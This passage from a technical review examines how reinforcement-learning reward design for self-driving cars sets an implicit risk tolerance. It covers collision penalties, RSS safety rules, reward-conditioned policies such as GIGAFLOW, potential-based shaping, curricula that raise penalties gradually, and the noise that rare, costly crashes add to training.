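*RefineDrive*, by Sun and colleagues, takes a stricter approach within the reward itself. It scores a planned path covering the next four seconds. A path counts as safe if it causes no collision for which the car is at fault, stays on the drivable area and passes a check on the time remaining before a possible collision. The reward is

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) × S + 0.25 × F × P

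F is 1 for a safe path and 0 for an unsafe one. S is a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the safety margins and falls if a violation happens early. P is progress, also from 0 to 1. An unsafe path therefore scores between 0 and 1, and a safe one between 2 and 2.75, so an unsafe path cannot outscore a safe one, however much progress it makes.

Sun and colleagues compared this layered reward with training on the benchmark's overall driving score. Both raised the progress score from 82.0 to 87.2. Training on the overall score lowered the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 98.7 to 98.2, while the layered reward kept it at 98.7.

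The strict ranking applies to paths whose outcome is known. A car on the road has to choose a path while the actions of others are still uncertain, and an algorithm that maximises expected reward can still trade safety for progress. Suppose a car can stay put, with a perfect safety score and no progress, for a reward of 2.5. If it drives on, it gets 2.75 when all goes well and 0 in the worst unsafe case. Driving on has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of that worst case is below 0.25/2.75, or about 9%. At 10 metres per second, a four-second path is 40 metres long, and the formula for the indifference point gives a tolerance of about 0.4 km per collision.

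The tolerance is therefore implicit in the three weights and in the definition of a safe path, and nobody has stated it as a collision rate. Giving safety absolute priority would not remove the need for a number that defines acceptable risk. If any reduction in the probability of a collision outweighed any amount of progress, the car would stay parked whenever parking was even slightly safer.

### Rules outside the learned policy

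Designers can also use rules, rather than the learned policy, to decide what is too dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of what every self-driving car must do to count as safe. Engineers can place such rules between the learned policy and the controls, so that the car follows the policy when the rules permit it and otherwise brakes or steers away. The learning algorithm must then use the action the car carried out, because if it used the policy's proposal, it would credit a dangerous proposal with the safe result of the correction.

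The rule for following another car is the worst-case braking calculation that Abouelazm and colleagues adapted for their risk penalty. The safe gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop minus the distance the front car needs.

Suppose both cars travel at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h. During a response time of one second, the rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, covering 15 metres and reaching 16 metres per second. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 32 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8, stops in about 12 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 35 metres. If the engineer assumes that the front car can brake at only 6, the safe gap falls to about 31 metres.

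Within its assumptions, the RSS model provides stronger assurance than any of the trained limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that cars obeying the RSS car-following rules do not collide in the direction of travel. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the broader claim that there would be no accidents if every car followed the rules. It adds that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

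In RSS, the risk tolerance is set by the assumed response times, accelerations and braking rates. Assuming a shorter braking distance for the car in front requires a larger gap, which reduces risk but makes the self-driving car slower to merge or pull out. The rules include no estimate of how often real traffic breaks these assumptions, for example when the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. Without that estimate, nobody can convert the settings into kilometres per collision.

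Strict rules can also bring back the problem of the car standing still. Li, Yu and colleagues tested a different rule layer, which changes the learned policy's steering and acceleration only as much as needed to keep a safe distance. With one fixed version of the rules, the car got stuck in 86.2% of drives in normal traffic and still had a violation rate of 4.6%. The layer's calculation assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, but real and simulated drivers often don't.

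The team then relaxed the rules when the policy's uncertainty was low and tightened them when it was high. The car got stuck in only 3.2% of drives, and the violation rate was almost unchanged at 4.5%. The rules begin to tighten when uncertainty exceeds its 95th percentile. This uncertainty threshold now helps determine how much risk the car takes, but nobody derived it from an acceptable number of collisions.

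## The view that the weights should be chosen after training

A designer who fixes a penalty or a limit must choose it before training and usually has to retrain to change it. On the fourth view, the designer trains for many possible weights, looks at how the car drives under each, and picks the trade-off before the car goes on the road.

One way to choose the weights after training is to train a separate policy for each of several reward functions and keep the whole set. Another is reward conditioning, in which a single policy receives the reward weights as an input, alongside the positions of the surrounding cars. Changing the weights then changes how the car drives, with no further training.

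### The case for waiting

Part of the argument comes from Knox and colleagues, who point out that values, preferences and driving culture can differ by region, so ideal reward design might require many reward functions. As an alternative, they suggest including the context in the car's observations, so that one policy can learn to serve many contexts and perhaps new ones. A policy that takes the reward weights as an input comes close to this.

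Values also change over time. A town might want very cautious cars in their first year and less cautious ones later. With a conditioned policy, the town would need a new setting instead of a new training run.

The most persuasive argument is that people can choose better once they see how the car would behave. Hardly anyone could say whether the intersection penalty should be 9 million or 90 million, but many more people could compare a car that arrives slightly sooner with one that crashes half as often.

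Reward conditioning may also keep a policy from learning to stand still early in training. If the training penalties range upwards from zero, some simulated cars face only small penalties when they drive, and what they learn goes into the same network that controls the more cautious cars. This benefit is plausible, but no experiment described here isolates it.

### Reusing experience for new weights

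Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate total for each kind of outcome, such as collisions, arrivals and seconds of delay, and combines the totals only when somebody supplies weights. Successor features are one way to do this. Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of outcomes φ:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

For a given policy, the algorithm learns to predict ψ, the discounted total of each outcome that will follow an action a in a state s. The expected return is then

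Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + …

The predictions ψ do not depend on the weights, so evaluating the policy under new weights takes only a new sum.

For example, of the two intersection policies compared earlier, the faster one crashes once in 100 trips and the slower one once in 1,000. Before collision penalties, their expected returns are 0.791 and 0.749. The faster policy scores higher with a penalty of 2 (0.771 against 0.747), and the slower one scores higher with a penalty of 10 (0.739 against 0.691). Neither comparison requires more driving. The algorithm can also combine stored policies by taking, in each situation, the action with the highest predicted return under any of them. If the predictions are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored policy.

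However, new weights cannot give the car a skill that the stored policies lack. At a penalty of 9 million, the slower policy scores about −9,000 and a parked car scores −1. Small prediction errors also become serious. An error of one in a million in the predicted chance of a collision shifts the score by 9 points, five times what the car gains by completing a crossing instead of standing still.

### GIGAFLOW

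*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known conditioned driving policy, which comes from GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. Up to 150 road users share a simulated map, and one network controls them all, from pedestrians to trucks. Each heads for a random goal, often through waypoints. At the start of an episode, the program draws new reward settings for each road user. The main settings are as follows.

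| Part of the reward | Range in training | Setting in the long test |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or goal | +1, fixed | +1 |
| Distance that counts as reaching it | 2 to 12 m | 10 m |
| Collision penalty, plus 0.1 per m/s of speed | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for crossing a stop line at red | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Penalty per comfort limit exceeded, at each step | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
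| Preferred offset from the lane centre | −0.5 to 0.5 m | 0 |

These settings determine a road user's reward, and the policy also receives them as an input, so it learns which way of driving earns the most reward under which settings. Some of them, such as the preferred offset, are not weights in a sum, so successor features could not handle them by simple addition. The policy receives only its own settings, so it has to drive among others whose priorities it does not know, including a few who are willing to go against traffic.

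A full training run covers a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion km and 9,500 years of driving. It takes just under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported rate of under $5 per million km, it costs less than $8,000.

For the long test, the team gave all 50 cars on a map the settings in the last column. The cars averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). For comparison, the team cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

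The test was easier than real traffic. Every car ran the same policy at its most careful collision setting, and the team removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement used in training. The team also slightly enlarged each vehicle in the policy's input, which added a safety margin.

The same system did less well among other kinds of traffic. In 44,097 short scenes in the Waymax simulator, based on recorded drives, it had 187 collisions. The team judged that the system was at fault in five of these and could have avoided them. It attributed the rest to simulated cars that swerved into the system's car and to scenes that began with a collision already under way. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so the system drove at most about 4,400 km, or about 900 km for each of the five collisions. Five collisions in such short scenes give only a rough estimate, but the rate is still more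 than 3,000 times higher than in self-play.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they chose settings that prioritise safety for the long test, and they put the collision, off-road and red-light penalties at the top of their ranges. The 3 million km figure is a measured result, since they did not derive the penalties from an acceptable crash rate. They also suggest tuning the settings until the policy drives like an ideal recorded driver, in which case the car's risk tolerance would come from that driver.

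### What the chooser can see

Choosing the weights after training works best if changing the collision weight visibly changes the driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried 200 random combinations of settings in recorded scenes and looked for the setting that best explained the differences between the resulting paths. They then fixed that setting and repeated the search. The collision weight was not among the six most influential settings, which concerned lane position, lane alignment, comfort and how closely the car had to approach its goal. The collision weight may matter mostly in rare, dangerous moments, but someone testing the settings on ordinary streets could easily miss its effect.

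Sisask and colleagues trained conditioned policies on the map of Tartu and varied the weights between 0 and 1. Cars hit the road edge more often when the penalty for it was low, but the rate stopped falling above a weight of 0.25. The team suspects that a car gains so little from hitting the edge that even a small penalty is enough.

Collisions between cars also depended on the other car's collision weight. Pairs in which both cars had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the cars had a weight that low, though only about a fifth of random pairs would include such a car. When one car had a low weight, the other's made little difference, so a passenger who picks the most careful setting still depends on how others drive.

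*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the 2026 benchmark that reuses GIGAFLOW's reward with small changes, shows that a setting's name can differ from how safely the car drives. The researchers ran one conditioned policy in three styles among rule-based cars. The aggressive style, with a collision weight of 0.2, collided most often. But the cautious style collided slightly more often than the normal one, which the researchers attribute to hesitation that provokes dangerous situations.

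The normal and cautious styles have the same collision weight, 3, but differ in other settings, such as the comfort penalty, which is twice as high in the cautious style. This difference suggests another possible cause. A car that brakes from 10 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared stops in 2.5 seconds and loses about 2.5 points for discomfort, while a car that collides at that speed loses 4. Under those weights, a car has little reason to brake hard unless a collision is more likely than not.

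Separately trained policies can also be hard to tell apart by their scores. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents with the same network and training data but different rewards. All three succeeded in about 97% of validation scenes. Yet an agent rewarded for progress gave 33.5% of its attention (the weight that the network places on each input) to the planned route, compared with 16.4% for an agent whose reward also penalised getting close to a collision. In the small sample of 50 validation scenes used to measure attention, however, the second agent ended eight drives early by colliding or leaving the road, while the first ended none.

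Whoever chooses the weights is also limited to the outcomes that the designer included before training. Sisask and colleagues' policy stopped for people waiting at a crossing in only 39% of tests, and a city could not ask for more by changing a weight, because the reward has no term for giving way to pedestrians.

### Whether conditioning makes policies more robust

Reward conditioning is also meant to fill the training traffic with varied drivers. The 2026 benchmark gives a good reason to want this variety. Its policies with fixed rewards hit rule-based cars far more often than cars like themselves, even after 100 billion training steps. The policy trained on the simple reward caused collisions in 0.9% of difficult scenes when the surrounding cars drove aggressively, 3.4% when they drove normally and 5.9% when they drove cautiously. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the behaviour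 met in training.

They consider GIGAFLOW's conditioning an effective remedy, but it requires enormous amounts of training, and the designer still has to choose the ranges from which to draw the weights. They did not run conditioned and unconditioned versions of the same planner through the same test, so the benchmark does not measure how much conditioning contributes.

Sisask and colleagues used conditioning, but their two policies collided or left the road in about 4% and 6% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.8% for GIGAFLOW. Their networks were a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on far less driving. Interest in the approach continues with *Pictura* (2026), which brings GIGAFLOW's features to a simulator in which each car receives a rendered view of the road from its own position.

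### The choice that remains

Knox and colleagues reply that whoever finally sets the weights also sets a risk tolerance. Their indifference-point check applies whether a designer fixed the weights before training or a city official fixed them afterwards. In the benchmark, for example, the aggressive style's collision weight implies a tolerance of only about 0.15 km per collision for a 91-metre trip at 10 metres per second. The cautious style's weight implies only about 0.4 km for the same trip, which nobody who wanted a cautious car would knowingly choose.

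A defender could reasonably reply that the official should ignore the weights and choose by measured results, but the official would still be trading collisions against travel time. Suppose that, over a million kilometres, one setting leads to ten collisions at an average speed of 30 km/h, and another leads to five at 29 km/h. The safer setting takes about 1,150 more hours of driving, or 230 hours per collision avoided. An official who picks the faster setting has decided that avoiding a collision is not worth 230 hours of delay. Measured results make that judgement easier to see, but only if someone calculates the delay per collision avoided.

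### Whether the training range reaches a real-world tolerance

At 10 metres per second, the heaviest collision penalty in GIGAFLOW's range is 4 points. A car that passes a waypoint every 100 metres earns 10 points per kilometre, so its tolerance is 0.4 km per collision. On a long stretch without waypoints, the car earns only about 0.25 points per kilometre for moving, so its tolerance is 16 km. A tolerance of 100,000 km would need a penalty of about a million points with the waypoints and 25,000 without them. The highest weight in the Tartu experiments is too low by a similar factor, since it gives a tolerance of about 0.6 km at 50 km/h.

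A policy can be much safer than its weights require, as at the intersection, and GIGAFLOW's 3 million km between incidents is an extreme case. The size of the penalty matters when driving more safely takes longer. GIGAFLOW's discounting makes a goal worth about 0.0033 points less if the car reaches it a second later. Saving that second justifies a crash risk of up to one in 1,200 with a penalty of 4, but would justify only one in 300 million with a penalty of a million.

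Such trades are common on real streets, for example when a parked van hides the pavement. GIGAFLOW does not explicitly model hidden road users, but its designers met the same trade at traffic lights. They kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less so that cars with a substantial red-light penalty would not run them to avoid a long wait.

The designer could widen the range, but drawing weights evenly between 0 and a million would give almost every car a crash penalty so heavy that, while still learning to drive, it would score best by staying parked. Drawing small and large weights equally often would help, but GIGAFLOW's training method would create another problem. To save time, it discards experience whose outcome differs from the network's prediction by less than about 1% of the largest difference. If the penalty for one crash can reach a million points, that threshold rises to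 around 10,000, and the program discards nearly all the experience from which the network could learn to reach a goal worth 1 point.

The designer would therefore have to change the filter as well as the range. Raising the top of the range gradually, as the most careful cars improve, would also keep parked cars from dominating early training. This would apply Knox and colleagues' rising training weight to a range of penalties instead of a single one.

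## Whether a temporary collision weight leads to the policy that the true reward asks for

Training with a light collision penalty is useful only if the final policy suits the heavy one. Knox and colleagues call their rising weight policy-invariant once the shaping ends. The term comes from a theorem about a different kind of shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged even while it is in use. A temporary collision weight can change the optimal policies while it is in use, so the final policy depends much more on how the training goes.

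### Shaping that cancels out

In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell considered a designer who gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. States nearer the goal might have a higher potential. Whenever the learner moves from a state s to the next state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Adding F to any reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To see why, write out the discounted extras for a drive through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

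[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with a term in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potential is zero where the drive ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every drive that starts in the same place. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, including among those that sometimes crash. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any shaping reward without this form, there is some task in which it changes the optimal policy.

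Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, report a failure that the theorem prevents. They trained a simulated rider to balance and steer towards a goal. In early experiments, the learner received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting rewards on the part of each lap that led towards the goal. With a potential that rises towards the goal, it would have lost those rewards on the rest of the lap.

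The requirement that the potential be zero when the drive ends matters especially for collisions. Suppose a designer encourages the intersection car with a potential that rises from 0 at the line to 20 at the far side, and ignores discounting. A car that crashes halfway has collected 10 points of shaping. If it keeps them, its return is −0.1 instead of −10.1, which is higher than the −1 for never moving. If the potential drops to zero when the drive ends, the last step subtracts the 10 points, and crashing again scores lower than never moving. Grzes (2017) set out this requirement in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

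A designer can also change the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the guarantee holds as long as the learner subtracts the same potential when it leaves a state as it added when it entered, because the terms then still cancel in pairs.

### Why a lighter collision penalty does not cancel out

If the true collision weight is 9 million and the training weight is 9,000, the learner in effect receives a bonus of 8,991,000 for every collision. Potential-based shaping adds the same total to every drive from a given start. This bonus goes only to drives that end in a crash, so no potential can produce it, except in a task where every policy crashes equally often.

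The bonus can therefore change which policy is best. In the earlier intersection comparison, the policy that crosses in four seconds and crashes once in 100 trips scores higher when the penalty is below about 4.7, and the slower, safer policy scores higher above that. Training with a penalty of 3 favors the faster policy, although the true reward favors the safer one.

If the best policy under the light collision weight never crashes, it is also best under any heavier weight, because raising the penalty lowers the scores only of policies that sometimes crash. In real traffic, though, any car that makes progress has some chance of a collision.

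Potential-based shaping can't replace the light collision weight as a solution to the standing-still problem, because it preserves the ranking of policies, which is usually its advantage. At the true weight, a beginner that crashes on half its trips has an expected return of about −4.5 million, and a parked car has −1. Shaping adds the same amount to both, so the parked car still has the higher return. It can give the learner earlier information about where its actions lead, but driving becomes worthwhile for this beginner only if the reward changes the ranking, as the light collision weight does.

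The remaining guarantee is rather weak. Once the training weight equals the true weight, the learner receives the true reward, so the optimal policies are those of the true reward. By that standard, any earlier reward would be policy-invariant, even a reward for crashing, as long as the true reward replaced it later. The guarantee also covers only which policies are optimal, and the algorithm may not find one of them. Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action will, in theory, reach the optimal policy from any starting point if it tries every action in every state often enough. A neural network with a limited amount of training has no such assurance, and what it learned early on can still affect its final policy.

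### What can go wrong on the way

The designer may stop training too soon. A training weight of 9,000 at the intersection corresponds to a tolerance of 100 km per collision, a thousand times less strict than the intended 100,000 km. Raising the weight to its true value on the last day of training would not be enough either, because the policy needs time to adapt.

The car may also go back to standing still if the weight rises faster than the policy improves. It would then gain no more driving experience, so training would not find a much safer way of driving even if one exists.

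The value estimates can also be out of date. After the weight rises from 9,000 to 9 million, a deep Q-learning network still predicts a penalty of 9,000 for a crash. It corrects that prediction only by learning from crashes, and a good policy causes few of them.

Stored experience can prolong the error. Deep Q-learning usually keeps past steps in a replay buffer and learns from each one many times. If the buffer stores the rewards as first received, the learner keeps training on the old collision penalty after the weight changes. The remedy is to store whether a collision happened and recalculate the reward with the current weight whenever the step is used. PPO largely avoids this problem because it discards its experience after each round of updates.

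### Experiments with a reward that gets harder

A robot learning to move smoothly has a similar problem, since it can avoid all penalties for rough movement by not moving. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025) split such rewards into a base part for the task and an auxiliary part for how the robot should move. The learner trains on the base part alone, then switches to the full reward once the value network's estimates for the policy's actions have been above a fixed threshold for 20,000 steps.

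The team tried this on 15 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, with an added penalty for large actions. They used two learning algorithms and two auxiliary weights, which makes 60 comparisons with ordinary training, and repeated each training four times with different random seeds. In their tables, the two-stage method's average score was higher in 36 comparisons, lower in 23 and tied in one. This supports a weaker claim than theirs, which is that the method was equal or better in almost all cases. The results were far enough apart that the standard deviations did not overlap in only eight comparisons, all from the same two tasks, and the two-stage method scored higher in all eight.

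The effect was large in those two tasks. When the robot had to spin an object with a finger, one algorithm scored −118 with ordinary training and 545 with two-stage training. With ordinary training, the robot never learned to spin the object, and most of its score came from the auxiliary part. The method therefore seems to help where the extra penalties stop the robot from learning the task, and to make little difference elsewhere.

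The team also trained a mobile robot to reach a goal among walls and moving obstacles. It succeeded more often with two stages, especially when the auxiliary weight was high. This task comes closest to driving, but its reward contains no collision penalty. Freitag and colleagues report that in their tests, penalising collisions mainly hindered exploration and did not lead to better final policies. They give no figures, do not state which penalties they tried, and do not report adding one in the second stage. In their set-up, a collision ends the drive and forfeits the 100 points for reaching the goal, so the robot already has a reason to avoid it. But running out of time forfeits the same 100 points, whereas a car needs a reward that penalises a crash far more than a missed trip. A designer cannot learn from their remark how to train with such a reward.

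A follow-up, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026), tests a schedule closer to the rising weight. The auxiliary part of the reward starts at zero and grows to its target share, usually over 200,000 steps. The increase begins once the base reward has levelled off and is at least 1.5 times that of a random policy. On four robot-arm tasks with a target share of 25%, the success rate rose from 62.1% with ordinary training to 97.6%. For the mobile robot, it rose from 52.4% to 65.8% on average. These results come from three seeds.

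With a target share of 75%, success on the robot-arm tasks fell to nearly zero with or without the gradual increase. The first stage is the same for every target, so the robots had almost certainly learned the tasks and then stopped completing them as the auxiliary share grew. They seem to have gone back to standing still, but that could also be the best policy under the full reward, which by then gave gentle movement three times as much weight as the task.

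Several details of the two studies bear on the other dangers:

- **Stopping early.** In the 2025 study, some runs never met the threshold for the second stage, and those runs had also learned the base task badly. Two of the threshold rules tested in 2026 never triggered in a swimming task. The levelling-off rule is less likely to get stuck because it does not require a particular score.
- **Outdated estimates.** Sudden and gradual changes gave similar results, with a slight advantage for the longer transitions. Freitag and colleagues suggest that this is because the base reward is part of the full one, so much of what the network has learned still applies.
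- **Stored experience.** Both studies keep the two parts of the reward separate in the replay buffer and recalculate the total. Deleting the buffer at the switch made little difference in the simpler tasks of the 2025 study but clearly harmed the mobile robot.
- **Early training.** Resetting the networks at the switch substantially reduced performance in 2025, so the first stage had left something useful behind. In 2026, the reset networks soon recovered.

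These results are encouraging for moderate changes in weight. However, the auxiliary weight in these experiments never exceeded 1, while the collision weight in the intersection schedule rises from 1.35 to 9 million. The 2026 study also kept the mobile robot's reward for reaching the goal out of the gradual change, so the mobile robot part of the study did not test a rising weight on an outcome.

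Freitag and colleagues mention two earlier projects that raised penalties step by step. Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) increased the weight of cost terms while training a walking robot, and Leyendecker and colleagues (2022) increased constraint weights as a robot got better at assembly.

### A collision penalty added partway through training

In *CuRLA*, Uppuluri, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a car in the CARLA simulator. The car trained for 3,500 drives, and after the first 1,500 the team added other traffic and a collision penalty at the same time. The penalty depends on the force of the impact, up to 1 point. The drive continues after a collision, and a car that drives perfectly at the target speed earns 1 point per step, so even a violent impact cancels the reward from only one such step.

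The team compared this car with two others. One had traffic from the beginning and received the penalty after 1,500 drives, and the other was an older design with no collision penalty. In training, this car averaged 22 km/h, the one with traffic from the beginning 20 and the older design 14. In evaluation, the speeds fell to 6, 5 and 4 km/h, and this car completed about 0.3 laps.

The first two cars also had a new speed reward, which probably explains much of the difference from the older design. No car received the penalty from the start, so the experiment does not show whether delaying it helped. Uppuluri and colleagues report distance and speed but no collision rates, so readers also cannot tell whether the penalty made the car safer.

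### A truck with costs in euros

Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a more realistic penalty and did not raise it gradually. They trained a simulated truck to drive 2.2 km on a motorway with a reward measured in euros. The reward subtracts €50 an hour for the driver and €0.50 per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and adds €2.78 for completing the trip. It subtracts €1,000 for a collision, a near-collision or leaving the road, which is roughly what the owner would have to pay on an insurance claim.

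The indifference formula gives this reward a tolerance of about 300 km per collision, if the driver's pay still counts as a cost while the truck stands still, up to the time limit of 500 seconds. That is far stricter than the rewards in the audit by Knox and colleagues, but about 300 times less strict than a tolerance of 100,000 km per collision.

After the truck learned to creep, the team tried a curriculum, which makes training harder in stages. The first stage covered safety and the driver's pay, the second added energy costs, and the third added the payment for arriving. The team also tried dividing the running costs by the distance covered, and multiplying the payment for arriving by 36.

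| Reward | Arrived | Ran out of time | Crashed or left the road | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real costs, one stage | 2.5% | 91.3% | 6.2% | 2.1 m/s |
| Real costs, three stages | 7.2% | 83.3% | 9.6% | 3.0 m/s |
| Costs per distance, one stage | 73.3% | 23.3% | 3.5% | 14.4 m/s |
| Costs per distance, three stages | 73.5% | 23.6% | 2.9% | 14.2 m/s |
| Payment for arriving × 36 | 98.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 18.2 m/s |

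Training in stages made little difference. With real costs, the truck arrived in 44.8% of trips after the first stage but in only 10.4% after the second, which added the cost of energy. A penalty much smaller than the one for collisions caused this relapse. The collision penalty was at full size from the start, so the experiment does not test Knox and colleagues' schedule.

Multiplying the payment by 36 worked well, but it also relaxed the tolerance from about one collision per 300 km to one per 22 km. The resulting truck still scored higher on the original reward than the trucks trained on it. Based on the reported averages and leaving out near-collisions, it would lose about €9 per trip under the real costs, while the truck trained on those costs in one stage would lose about €69. This supports the view that the best reward for learning can differ from the true one. But a truck that never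 moved would lose only €7, so the true reward favors staying parked over driving like any of these trucks.

None of these experiments raises a collision penalty from a light training weight to a realistic true weight, so the proposal's central step is plausible but unproven. There is also a particular reason to expect trouble near the end of the schedule.

### The noise from rare, expensive collisions

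In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued that a collision penalty heavy enough to ensure safety makes the returns too noisy to learn from.

Suppose every drive without an accident returns between −1 and 1, and an accident returns −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the expected return by p × r. When that product is tiny, the learner can gain more by driving recklessly than it loses in accidents. To keep accidents that rare, the designer therefore needs a penalty r much larger than 1/p. But the variance of the return, the average squared distance from its mean, is then approximately p × r², which is larger than r.

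At the intersection, a true collision weight of 9 million makes driving and parking equally good at a crash rate of 2 in 10 million trips. At that rate, the variance of the return from driving is about 0.0000002 × 9,000,000², or 16 million, so the standard deviation is about 4,000. A completed crossing returns only 1.8 more than staying put, which is tiny by comparison.

Isele's wait-or-go network trained on 250,000 crossings. At this crash rate, about 95% of such training runs would contain no crash, so driving would look perfectly safe. In most of the others, a single crash would lower the average return by 36 points, making driving look disastrous. Dividing all the rewards by 9 million would not help, because it would shrink the noise and the differences in reward that matter by the same factor.

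The rising weight postpones this problem. The table uses the earlier schedule, in which the training weight is half the break-even penalty. The last column gives the number of trips needed to bring the standard error of the average return down to 0.1.

| Crash rate | Training weight | Standard deviation of the return | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 800 |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 9 | 8,000 |
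| 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 90 | 810,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 900,000 | 900 | 81 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 9 million | 2,850 | 810 million |

Early in training, the small collision weight keeps the noise in the returns low. Each further hundredfold reduction in crashes then makes the returns ten times noisier, and the noise reaches its full level when the learner should be making its final improvements.

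Computing has become much cheaper since 2016, which weakens the argument somewhat. To distinguish a policy that crashes twice in 10 million crossings from one that crashes once, with a difference of two standard errors, a designer needs to simulate about 120 million crossings, or 2.4 million km, for each policy. GIGAFLOW's simulated driving costs less than $5 per million km. But training consists of a great many small changes to the policy, and GIGAFLOW's entire run of 1.6 billion km would cover only about 330 such comparisons.

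Freitag and colleagues train their value networks with a smooth L1 loss, a common safeguard that limits how far any single large error can shift an estimate. This steadies learning when rewards are moderate, but it can make matters worse when a large penalty is rare. Suppose a decision leads straight to a crash once in five million times, at a penalty of 9 million, and otherwise makes no difference. The average penalty is 1.8, but the estimate that minimises this loss is about 0.0000002. The policy would hardly take the crash penalty into account, even though the reward function contains the right value.

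Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also considered a standard remedy, which is to subtract a baseline (a prediction of the return) and train on the difference. They objected that the baseline must be estimated from the same noisy returns. Instead, they took safety out of the learning. The learned part of their system chooses aims, such as which cars to give way to, and a planner with fixed safety rules finds the path. They demonstrated the system on a difficult merge but did not compare it with other methods. As with RSS, the risk tolerance is then in the planner's rules.

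### Learning more from rare collisions

If the starting policy is safe enough for driving to outscore parking at the true weight, the designer can do without a temporary weight. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started with a policy that imitated human drivers. A better starting policy doesn't reduce the noise, however, because the safer the policy is, the longer the learner has to wait for a crash to learn from.

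Showing the learner more dangerous scenes addresses the noise directly. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, note that most driving contains almost no information about safety. They prove that if ordinary scenes contribute nothing to the learning signal on average, a learner can ignore them without bias. If critical events make up one millionth of the data, ignoring the ordinary scenes can reduce the variance by a factor of a million. They add that the critical events must include near misses as well as crashes, because the learner also needs to see how a car avoided a crash.

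The factor of a million depends on the assumption that the signal is typically as large in ordinary scenes as in critical ones, which Liu and Feng consider reasonable early in training. With a penalty of 9 million, however, nearly all the variance comes from crashes. Ignoring ordinary scenes would remove little of it, so the designer also has to produce more critical events.

Suppose every crash at the intersection happens because another driver does something rare, and the simulator makes that behaviour 1,000 times as common. If the learner counts each resulting crash at one thousandth of its weight, the expected return stays the same and its standard deviation falls from about 4,000 to about 130. Without this correction, the car learns as if the collision weight were 9 billion, so its risk tolerance is no longer the one the designer wrote down. Starting more drives in difficult scenes is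 less of a problem, because the best action in each scene stays the same as long as the network can tell the scenes apart.

Two studies suggest that choosing training scenes well considerably improves a driving policy. In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained policies on more than 100,000 recorded scenes and compared six ways of favouring the informative ones. When all data was equally likely to be sampled, the policy collided in 16.0% of simulated tests. The best method favoured moments when five simpler models produced different actions, and it reduced collisions to 5.5%. Collisions are still common at that rate, so the result does not show how the method would work at rates near one in a million.

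In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026) generate dangerous scenes to suit the current policy. A second network changes the speed or timing of selected road users, or the car's own starting state. It learns to raise a threat score that combines closeness to other vehicles, the time left before a possible collision, and actual crashes. During training, they increase the share of threatening scenes rather than the collision penalty. After about 4 million km of simulated driving, the policy scored 96.7% for avoiding collisions on the harder stage of a planning benchmark, 2.2 points above the previous best.

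The threat score is also an example of a third remedy, a dense risk estimate, which gives the learner information at every step instead of only at a crash. Hu and colleagues use the threat score to choose scenes. Abouelazm and colleagues added a risk estimate to the reward as a penalty, which changes the risk tolerance unless the designer later removes the penalty.

Potential-based shaping can use the estimate without that side effect. The potential of a state could be −9 million times the estimated chance of a crash from there. Without discounting, a car that pulls out into a gap with an estimated crash risk of one in a million loses 9 points immediately and gets them back when it is safely across. The learner is thus penalized when it makes the risky decision, but the ranking of policies stays the same even if the estimate is wrong.

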